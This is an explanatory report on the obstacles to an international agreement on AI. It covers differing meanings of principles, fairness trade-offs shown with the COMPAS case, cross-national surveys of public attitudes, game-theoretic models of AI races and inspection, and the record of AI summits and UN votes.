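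*Safety* is especially hard to translate, because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit output that threatens state power or national unity, so a chatbot could fail a Chinese safety review for its answer about Taiwan. A British safety tester would ignore that answer and check whether the chatbot helps people make weapons. Both governments would presumably want the weapons test, so they could agree on part of what safety requires.

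*Human-centred* is often a catch-all for whatever people value. In its guide for designers, IBM asks them to keep the norms of their user group in mind. The DCO wants AI to assist workers rather than displace them. If a port replaces its crane drivers with software and cuts the price of imported food, the system may suit its users but still fail the DCO's test.

In China's 2023 initiative, *sovereignty* mainly means that no state should use AI to interfere in another's internal affairs. European officials more often use the word to mean less dependence on foreign chips and cloud services, and many developing countries want control over data about their own citizens. A law requiring foreign companies to store data locally could serve all three aims, while one requiring a foreign chatbot to follow local censorship serves only the first.

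### Fairness in numbers

Documents also define *fairness* in several ways. Corrêa and colleagues quote one that calls for AI to provide opportunities for all and another that calls only for it not to harm people unjustly. Even if governments agreed on a narrow meaning, such as software treating two groups equally, they would have to choose between conflicting tests for it.

In 2016 journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black people as high risk almost twice as often as white people. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a high score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that both sides could be right, because the two groups had different rates of recorded reoffending.

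Suppose that 50% of group A and 20% of group B will reoffend. A program flags people as high-risk, and in both groups it misses 20% of those who will reoffend. Its *precision*, the share of flagged people who do reoffend, is 80% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
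| Precision | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

The *false positive rate* is the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the program flags anyway. An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. Chouldechova's identity gives the general relationship, where *p* is the share of a group that will reoffend:

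false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the program makes no false accusations or catches nobody.

A regulator can make the false positive rates equal, but another measure of accuracy then gets worse. If the program wrongly flagged 20% of innocent people in group B, it would flag 160 of them along with the 160 reoffenders it correctly flags, and precision there would fall to 50%. If the regulator required 80% precision and a 5% false positive rate in both groups, the program could correctly flag only 100 of the 500 reoffenders in group A and would miss the other 80%.

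The DCO's text requires outcomes that are consistent across demographic groups, which could serve as another test. If this means flagging the same share of each group, the program fails, because it flags half of group A and a fifth of group B. Better engineering would reduce the errors but would not settle which kind matters most. Governments might also dispute the 50% and 20% figures, because courts and police record arrests and convictions rather than all crimes, so a group that the police watch more closely can appear to reoffend more often.

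### From principles to law

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that agreement on principles can hide disagreements. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, but Mittelstadt thought the medical principles work because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of helping patients and owe them duties of care, while AI developers usually work for companies with other interests. Medicine has a long professional history and tested ways of turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees. It also has licensing bodies and malpractice law to deal with doctors who break the rules.

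The comparison with medicine applies fairly well to governments, because rival states have no shared aim comparable to a patient's health, and no licensing body can strike off a state as it can a doctor. But medicine did not always have these safeguards. In the United States, a national commission's 1979 Belmont Report set out three broad principles for research on human subjects, and federal regulators then wrote more detailed rules.

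Defenders of vague principles see them as a first step towards AI legislation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces how fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy made their way into law. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, refers to ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019. However, *Tracing the Moving Target* (Deoda and Natani, 2026) follows concepts of AI ethics through EU documents from 2018 to 2025 and describes how some enter official discussion and later fade from it.

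The EU could turn principles into law because it has a parliament to choose between competing interpretations. The world's states have no common legislature, so each can turn the same principle into a different law. The European example is therefore weak evidence that principles will lead to a global treaty, even if governments act on them at home.

States may find it easier to agree on technical rules. *Understanding AI and power* notes that international cooperation on standards works well for technical specifications but is less successful on ethics. Labels for AI-generated content are a promising area for agreement. China has required them since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic output in a form that machines can detect. European legislators mainly wanted to prevent deception, while Chinese regulators also want to trace content they prohibit. China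 and the EU could adopt a common label format without settling that difference, and inspectors could check files for the labels.

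## What people in different countries want from AI

Published lists of AI principles contain little about public opinion, but researchers have questioned ordinary people in many countries. Their answers matter to an agreement because elected governments find it easier to ratify and keep difficult commitments when voters support them.

### Dilemmas about driverless cars

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), published in Nature, reports the largest study of this kind. Visitors to a website called the Moral Machine saw a driverless car that could not avoid killing someone, and they chose who would die by having it stay on course or swerve. The choice might be between three elderly pedestrians and two adults and a child in the car (Quartz, *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*). About 2.3 million people made 40 million such choices.

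Most visitors preferred to save the larger group, and the young rather than the old. The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters by preference. Sophos' *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (2018) describes a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one of Latin America, France and some French territories. The preference for the young was stronger in the Southern cluster than in the Eastern one, according to MIT News. These clusters are a poor guide to which governments agree on AI, since Japan is grouped with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia rather than with the United States.

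Critics doubted that the results should guide policy at all. *Why the moral machine is a monster* (2019) points out that visitors also favoured the fit over the overweight and the rich over the homeless. Few governments would put those preferences into law. The forced choice may have produced some of them, because visitors could not ask the car to ignore such differences. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported in *Life and death decisions* (2020) that, when given that option, people mostly want cars to treat everyone equally. The philosopher John Harris, in *The Immoral Machine* (2019), rejected the idea that officials should find out what the public prefers and program cars to match. Real cars also cannot tell a doctor from a criminal. They seldom face a choice between two deaths with certain outcomes, and regulators spend far more time on whether they brake soon enough.

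### Safety or innovation

A *conjoint experiment* comes closer to the choices governments face than a survey that asks about each policy feature separately. Researchers show people two policies side by side, vary several features of each at random, and ask which policy they prefer, so respondents cannot ask for everything at once.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults in seven countries, at least 2,000 in each. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. The proposals differed in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

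If someone prefers national safety rules developed by companies to international innovation rules developed by governments, any of the three features could explain the choice. But because the features were combined at random, researchers can use all 128,000 comparisons to measure the effect of each one separately. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and proposals aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. The gaps for the other two features were only about 3 points.

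The table gives the gaps by country in percentage points. A negative number means people preferred the opposite, and a dagger marks gaps small enough to be due to chance.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Governments over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4† |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0† | 7.0 |
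| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0† | 1.6† | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3† | 10.5 | −4.0 |

Lundgren and Tallberg describe the preference for safety as common to all seven countries, but the evidence for China and India is weak. Respondents in both countries leaned towards safety, though the results are statistically significant only when the researchers leave out the weights that correct for unrepresentative samples. Even so, China had the highest average support for regulation of the seven countries, at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, while India had the lowest, at 4.8.

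The last column is discouraging for anyone who hopes public pressure will produce a treaty. People in five countries preferred international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Support for international rules was strongest for warfare, where they led national rules by 5 points overall, but even there Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules.

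### Who thinks AI is good for humanity

The World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs, covers more countries but asks the much broader question of whether AI is good or bad for humanity. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analysed provisional data on 40,960 people in 24 country samples, which include the United States, Japan, Nigeria and Indonesia but not China, India or Russia. About 57% of those who chose an answer said AI was good, and another 4,730 people had never heard of it.

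Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict each person's view of AI from their other questionnaire answers. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time. The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse. Those who answered "better" were more likely to approve of AI, and the question ranked among the leading predictors in all 24 samples. Approval was also more common among people who had a university education, used email, were open to immigration or liked decisions to be made by experts. These correlations do not show that teaching people science would make them favour AI.

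People's broader outlooks predicted much less about their views on AI. The researchers sorted respondents into eleven groups by their values and social position, without using those views. Approval ranged only from 49% in a group of religious traditionalists to 62% in a group of secular individualists, and three other religious groups were above 60%. Differences between the groups accounted for less than 1% of the variation in views.

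The same value could also be linked to higher approval of AI in one group and lower approval in another. Among moderately secular people, those who relied less on religious authority and inherited family duties were more likely to approve of AI. Among people who trusted institutions and belonged to many organisations, those who relied less on religious authority and family duties seemed less likely to approve, although this result is statistically weak. This may be because independent-minded people can see AI either as rational progress or as a new authority that nobody can question.

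The link between optimism about science and approval of AI varied in a similar way. In ten mostly rich and secular countries and territories, a typical step up in optimism went with a 14-point rise in the likelihood of approving of AI. In ten others, including Kenya, Colombia and Malaysia, the rise was 8 points. In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, the estimate was slightly negative but not distinguishable from zero. These four had the highest average approval, at 66%, and the lowest optimism about science. The approval average leaves out people who had not heard of AI, who were especially common in Egypt and Indonesia. Still, an appeal to scientific progress that wins support for AI in Sweden may do little in Egypt.

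### Ranking ethical principles

Approval of AI does not show which principles people want it to follow. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied people's preferences among the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in published guidelines. Their 829 participants were 246 Americans, 228 Germans, 205 Chinese and 150 Australians. Each imagined using AI for medical treatment, a bank loan or education, and chose eleven times between two systems that followed different sets of four principles.

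Privacy came first, followed by fairness, transparency, trust and avoiding harm. Sustainability and solidarity came last. The differences were modest. The results imply that about 56% of people would choose a system that offered privacy over an otherwise identical one that offered solidarity instead. Priorities also varied with the system's purpose. Fairness came first for loans, and avoiding harm counted for more in medicine.

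Privacy influenced Chinese participants' choices about a third as much as Germans' and about a fifth as much as Australians'. Avoiding harm also had less influence in China, where fairness and transparency mattered most. These differences are hard to interpret because the Chinese participants came from a different online panel and were on average almost ten years younger than the Americans. Most principles had less influence in China than elsewhere, which could mean that participants there cared less about them or answered less carefully.

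Carroll and colleagues also grouped participants by their pattern of choices. The largest group (47%) had no clear preferences beyond a slight one for responsibility, and Chinese participants were especially likely to belong to it. The researchers suggested that these people may trust institutions to oversee AI. But people who were tired or confused by the task would choose in much the same way, so the result is weak evidence that half the public is happy to leave AI ethics to regulators.

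### What people ask of chatbots

The researchers supplied the list of principles, which also affects their order. In the PRISM survey, 1,500 people instead described in their own words how an AI language model should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) classified the answers by the values they expressed. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them and no other value in more than 23%. Only 2% asked for privacy, and nobody mentioned democracy. Many of the same people might have chosen privacy from a list, since people giving a short answer about chatbots write what comes to mind first.

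People even disagreed about what truthfulness meant. Some wanted claims backed by experts or reliable sources. Others wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and a few wanted to hear unpopular views that they thought were suppressed by political correctness. A chatbot's report of the scientific consensus on vaccines would satisfy the first group but might look like propaganda to the last.

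People disagreed on other questions. Of the 229 who mentioned whether AI should behave like a human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 162 who mentioned safeguards on what AI may say, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Classifying the answers required judgement, and two people who independently coded a tenth of them agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The respondents were all English-speaking online workers, and few were from poorer countries.

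### Publics and their governments

In some respects, people in different countries agree more than their governments do. Americans prefer safety to innovation almost as strongly as Germans and Britons do, although the US government has emphasised innovation and self-regulation by companies. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated support for all eight combinations of features in their experiment. The least popular was national, company-led regulation in support of innovation, which they considered close to current American policy. The most popular was international, government-led regulation for safety, with fairly similar support in China, Europe and the United States. Of the major powers, the EU has the policy closest to this combination.

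Chinese respondents favoured national rules made by government most, whether the aim was safety or innovation. This preference fits China's state-led domestic regulation better than its promotion of a new international AI organisation. Brazilians slightly preferred rules developed by technology firms, perhaps because people who doubt that their state can regulate AI look for an alternative.

The experiment also left out much of what developing countries want from an agreement. It did not cover whether rich countries should share computing power or pay for training, although governments put capacity-building first in the consultations for the UN forum. Indians and South Africans who chose international rules may have hoped for help of this kind, or for protection from foreign companies.

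### Comparing answers across countries

Translation can create or hide differences between countries' answers. Carroll and colleagues had one translator put their questions into Chinese and German and another put them back into English, to check for changes in meaning. This method catches mistakes, but a correct translation can still have different associations. For example, a Chinese respondent who chooses safety (*anquan*) may be thinking of security against crime or disorder.

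Survey results also depend on the answers people can choose from. In the World Values Survey, nobody in the Moroccan or Singaporean sample said they had not heard of AI. Flanders and Nungsari warn that such results may come from the questionnaire or its translation rather than universal awareness. In one country, the estimated share of people able to judge AI changed by 32 percentage points depending on how the researchers counted "don't know" answers.

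Online panels tend to miss poorer and less educated people. In the seven-country experiment, 58% of the Indian sample had a university degree or expected to get one, far more than in India as a whole. The researchers gave extra weight to less educated respondents, so some Indian answers counted 17 times as much as an average one. But weighting cannot recover the opinions of people who never go online. More than half of the Indian respondents also failed an attention check, although excluding everyone who failed barely changed the overall results.

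Research on public attitudes to AI has a similar bias towards rich countries. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on the subject. Of these, 28% covered the United States, 8% China and 6% India. Only about a tenth compared several countries.

People in authoritarian states may also hide their views. A Chinese respondent might think it unwise to say they prefer companies to the government as the source of rules, so caution could explain part of the 10.5-point preference for government. A conjoint experiment gives respondents some protection, because someone who picks a company-led proposal could have picked it for another feature. A *list experiment*, which Lundgren and Tallberg did not use, can protect them more. Respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, and one randomly chosen group sees an extra, sensitive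 statement. The difference between the groups' averages estimates the share of people who agree with that statement.

Even an accurate survey would not predict what governments do. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety over innovation was about 8.5 points weaker among people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these. Officials and politicians come disproportionately from the first group. Voters may also care more about prices or crime than about AI, in which case a government can ignore their views on AI.

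Respondents also did not have to give anything up to choose safety. Lundgren and Tallberg did not ask whether people would accept slower growth or foreign inspectors in their country's data centres, or whether they would still want limits on AI if a rival state might secretly break them.

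## Why rival states fail to agree even when both would gain

A government whose voters want limits on AI may still refuse them if it expects a rival to break them in secret. Game theorists study this problem by assigning numbers to how much each side values each possible outcome, then working out what each side would do. They can use these models to test whether faster inspections or a bigger prize would make a deal easier, but not to predict whether two real governments will reach one, because the numbers are invented.

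### The temptation to cheat

Suppose two states each choose between restraining their AI development and racing. If both restrain themselves, each receives the reward R. If both race, each receives the punishment P. If only one races, it receives the temptation T, and the other receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a *prisoner's dilemma* when T is the largest payoff, followed by R, then P, then S.

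| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Race | T = 5 | P = 1 |

A state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival also races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is a positive number that represents how intense the rivalry is. If safety work slows development, a state that does more of it loses security unless its rival does the same, so both cut safety to the minimum. The formula has no term for a catastrophe that would harm both sides, on the grounds that governments see defeat by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control over AI as a more distant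 one. Without that assumption, the conclusion that both states cut safety to the minimum might not follow.

States usually deal with each other many times, which gives them a way out. Each can restrain itself as long as the other does, and return to racing permanently if it discovers a breach. Let k be the number of periods before a breach is discovered, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next period compared with the present one. A state that keeps the agreement receives R in every period. A cheater receives T for k periods and P from then on. Adding up the weighted payoffs, keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if

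R / (1 − δ) ≥ [T × (1 − δ^k) + P × δ^k] / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9, the left-hand side is 0.53 after six periods and 0.48 after seven, so the agreement holds if the other side discovers breaches within six periods. A state receives 30 in total if it keeps the agreement, 28.7 if it cheats undetected for six periods, and 30.9 if it does so for seven.

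T might rise to 11 if governments came to believe that the first state with very advanced AI would dominate the others. The right-hand side would then be 0.8, and the agreement would survive a delay of only two periods. Detection would have to be faster because the prize is larger. If a period is a month, inspectors would have two months instead of six to find a secret training run. Detection could be slower if the race were more harmful. With T back at 5 and P lowered from 1 to −5, the agreement could survive a delay of 15 periods.

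In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derived an equivalent condition for agreements between states. Fearon also pointed out that the threat of retaliation can fail when cheating changes which state will be stronger later. The formula assumes that a cheater falls back to P once its rival responds, but a state that had used the time before the response to gain a decisive lead in AI might have nothing to fear from it.

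The design of an agreement can make such a lead less likely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on safeguards built into AI chips, compares possible agreements by how much the first state to break one would improve its chance of winning the race. It considers an agreement based on verification probably the more stable kind, even though either side could suddenly abandon it, because a defector would find it hard to build a large lead. The model has only two major states or blocs, and the conclusion holds only if the verification works and the agreement deals with the risks that led to it.

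### When restraint is better than winning

In a *stag hunt*, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Suppose a state gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races while its rival holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. If p is the chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore at least as good as racing only if p is two-thirds or more. Both states will race if each thinks the other has only an even chance of holding back, even though neither wants to cheat.

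*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. In a trust dilemma, a state would break an agreement only if it believed that another state was breaking it. The paper concludes that an agreement could work even if verification were far from perfect, because the race is so dangerous that both sides have much to gain from avoiding it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues, using a mathematical model, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

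Whether states are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous AI is. Suppose the payoffs are those from the prisoner's dilemma, but racing may also cause a catastrophe in which each state loses 10 points. For simplicity, the chance of catastrophe is the same whether one state races or both do.

| Chance of catastrophe | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
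| 10% | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | Stag hunt |

The game changes when the risk passes 20%. Two officials who want the same things for their country can therefore disagree about whether a rival would cheat, because one puts the risk at 10% and the other at 30%.

A government that is worried about the risk may still race if its rival is less worried. If it puts the risk at 30% but knows that its rival puts it at 10%, it will expect the rival to race, and will race too unless the agreement includes a way to detect violations quickly enough. Scientific evidence that convinces both governments could therefore help an agreement more than evidence that convinces only the more cautious one.

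*The Manhattan Trap* may also underestimate how much trust a stag hunt can require. If a government thinks that falling behind would mean domination by its rival, S might be −4 instead of 0. With the other payoffs at 4, 3 and 2, it would hold back only if it thought the rival was at least 86% likely to do the same. A government that favors restraint because it fears catastrophe may therefore still race because it fears being the only one to hold back.

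### Holding out for better terms

Even states that trust each other to keep a deal still have to agree on its terms. Suppose the United States and China would both gain from a limit on computing power for AI. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead, while an equal ceiling would remove it. Each country could prefer either deal to a race and still refuse the one that favours its rival.

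Fearon modelled cooperation in two stages. The states first bargain over which of two deals to adopt, each waiting for the other to give in, and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which either can cheat. States that care more about the future are less tempted to cheat, because they have more to lose. But they also hold out longer in the bargaining, because they gain more from better terms that will last a long time.

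If neither side gives in at once, the average delay in Fearon's basic model is

D / [r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)]

D is the difference in value between the better deal and the worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement. The discount rate r is low when states care a lot about the future. If D is 1, each state loses 5 a year and r is 10% a year, the average delay is one year. If r falls to 2%, the delay rises to five years. Doubling both states' losses would halve the delay.

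The result depends on there being only two possible deals. The United States and China could compromise, for instance by agreeing on a freeze that gradually turns into an equal ceiling. Fearon acknowledged that when states can offer such compromises at any time, it is unclear from bargaining theory whether patience causes delay.

Fearon's main historical example is the early Cold War. American officials said that disarmament was unenforceable because the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, but Fearon thought disagreement over terms was the greater obstacle. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He saw this as bargaining power that the United States should not give up for little in return. A government that expects its lead in AI to grow has the same reason to wait,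 and so does a rival that expects to catch up. They cannot both be right, but talks can stall for years while each believes that waiting will improve its position.

Fearon expected governments to bargain less seriously when they thought no deal could be enforced. They might not negotiate at all, or might sign vague commitments for political purposes. The many declarations on AI fit this prediction, although governments that simply did not want limits might sign them too.

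The model also suggests that states would agree on a short pause in AI development more quickly than on permanent rules, because the terms matter less. But a pause with a known end gives states less reason to comply, because one caught cheating near the end would lose little.

### What inspectors learn

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, use a model to explain why states so often refuse the monitoring that would make limits on weapons enforceable. In the model, one state may secretly arm, and another may respond with sanctions, more weapons of its own or war. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned against its rival than keep the agreement.

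Suppose a state will sign only if inspectors have at least a 60% chance of catching a violation each year, but its rival can safely accept at most a 40% chance. No level of inspection satisfies both. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives the same result when detection is immediate (k = 0), because cheating then never benefits a state.

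Coe and Vaynman discuss the case of Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Inspectors who learned enough to confirm that the weapons were gone would also have learned how to reach Saddam.

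Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to watch. They reached no such agreement on aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers and only inspectors could check the factories. Britain resisted inspections because it feared revealing how few weapons it had.

An AI treaty could face the same problem. An inspector checking whether a data centre is training a prohibited model might also learn how a company designs its models, what military work the building hosts and where its security is weak. The United States and the Soviet Union overcame a similar difficulty in their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by designing inspections that exposed less.

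Coe and Vaynman see this conflict between transparency and security in some of the same Cold War talks that Fearon explained mainly by bargaining. In a 1951 report that supports their view, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but would also expose more American secrets. Both obstacles may have been present, but they call for different remedies. Better inspection technology would help two states that fear for their secrets, but it would do little if each state is waiting for the other to accept worse terms.

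### When civilian and military technology look alike

The technology determines how much inspectors need to see and how much else they learn by accident. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares weapons technologies by how easily observers can distinguish military from civilian versions, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Inspectors need closer access when the versions look alike, and that access exposes many other secrets when the technology is widely used.

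| Technology | Military and civilian versions | Use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets since 1970 | Easy to tell apart | Narrow | Agreements with several kinds of monitoring |
| Nuclear technology | Hard to tell apart | Narrow | Agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Ships | Easy to tell apart | Wide | Agreements that states checked through their own intelligence |
| Cyber weapons | Hard to tell apart | Wide | No agreement |

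Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the last row a "dead zone". Space technology entered it in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and by the 1980s both armies and businesses depended on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. American officials wanted inspections but feared what inspections of their own satellites would reveal.

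A technology can also become easier to control. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, when Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not, and the United States and the Soviet Union reached their first agreement on strategic arms. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe stress the changes in the rockets. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, states could make an AI agreement easier to reach by keeping military and civilian computing in separate buildings.

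Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. The same software can serve a hospital or an army, and observers might need access to its inner workings to tell which. They classified their 29 historical episodes themselves and judged that 23 strongly supported their theory. Only five episodes fell into the dead zone, and one of those was motor vehicles, which few governments can have wanted to restrict. The study also left out technologies that only improve other weapons, as AI often does, so the prediction about AI goes beyond the cases they tested.

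A limit on every large training run would avoid part of the problem, because inspectors would not have to decide whether a run was civilian or military. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could similarly have banned all motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have been easier to monitor but very damaging to their economies. The harm from a general limit on AI would depend on how many useful civilian systems it prevented.

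Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with AI rather than what they possess. For example, a treaty could prohibit AI-assisted attacks on hospitals without requiring access to any software. But other states could respond only after an attack had done its damage.

### How a race affects safety

Safety could also suffer in a race even if every developer wanted to avoid a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

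Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

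More information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example with e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67% if each team knows its own capability, and is the same if both capabilities are public. A leading team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners on safety.

The teams in the model choose their safety levels only once and have no agreement to enforce, so the model's result is a weak argument against monitoring. In a repeated game, states need information about each other to detect cheating. The danger is greatest when states publish their progress without agreeing on any limit, because they learn how close the race is but have no way to punish a rival for taking risks.

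### Politics, companies and false alarms

Most of these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. But a leader who wants to make a new offer may first have to win over ministries, the armed forces and the legislature. Fearon suggests this is one reason states hold out instead of compromising. Officials can also exaggerate the need for secrecy. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders concluded in the 1980s that their armed forces opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence, and this conclusion helped make the 1987 missile treaty possible.

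Companies also make agreement harder, because they own many of the data centres that inspectors would visit. Vaynman and Volpe note that the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention to protect its trade secrets. An AI company might train a prohibited model without its government's knowledge. The rival state would see a breach but could not easily tell whether the government had approved it.

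Agreements among many states need more trust than agreements between two. In the stag hunt described above, a state restrains itself if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. Suppose it faces five rivals, and any one of them could ruin the agreement by racing. Even if each independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all five do is only 59%, below the two-thirds threshold. However, a large group can put pressure on a state that holds out for better terms, because the others can go ahead without it. This would be less effective against the United States or China, since an agreement on advanced AI would achieve little if either stayed out.

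Governments also misread each other. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors largely to protect himself, but American officials took this as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman's basic model leaves out such mistakes by assuming that monitoring can miss a violation but never reports one that did not happen. They say that a modest number of false alarms would not change their results, but that a deal becomes harder to sustain as the number grows.

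False alarms could be common with AI, since training a large weather model might look the same from outside as a prohibited training run. If there were a 5% chance of a false alarm each year, and both sides returned to racing after the first one, the agreement would have about a 60% chance of lasting ten years. The parties could investigate before they retaliate, but that would give a real cheater more time before the other side responded.

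## How states have voted and negotiated on AI

Votes, signatures and official statements are more direct evidence of which limits on AI governments would accept than models with invented payoffs. Governments do, however, tailor what they say in public to their audience. In the UN's general debate, the annual round of speeches by national leaders, 128 delegations raised AI in 2026, up from five in 2022. But a leader who mentions AI may want a treaty on it or only a share of the investment.

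The table lists the main civilian texts and votes. None of them creates legal duties for states.

| Text | Date | Support | Who stood aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Russia did not take part |
| UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | Consensus | Nobody |
| UN resolution on capacity-building | July 2024 | Consensus | Nobody |
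| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60 signatories | The US and the UK refused to sign |
| UN appointment of the scientific panel | February 2026 | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions | The US and Paraguay voted against |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | None of the major powers |
| UN committee draft on AI governance | November 2026 | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions | The US, the EU's members, the UK, Japan and others voted against |

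### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participating governments, including China and the United States, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again, but set no limits on what anyone could build. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers went slightly further and agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. Twenty-seven countries and the EU signed that statement, but China did not, although it attended.

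In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted AI resolutions proposed by the United States and China. The American resolution, adopted in March, had more than 120 co-sponsors, including China. It called on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, though it covered only non-military uses. The Chinese resolution, adopted in July, dealt with capacity-building, and the United States co-sponsored it. The two rivals gave up little by supporting each other's resolutions, because both were recommendations and each government could decide for itself whether its own systems met the standard.

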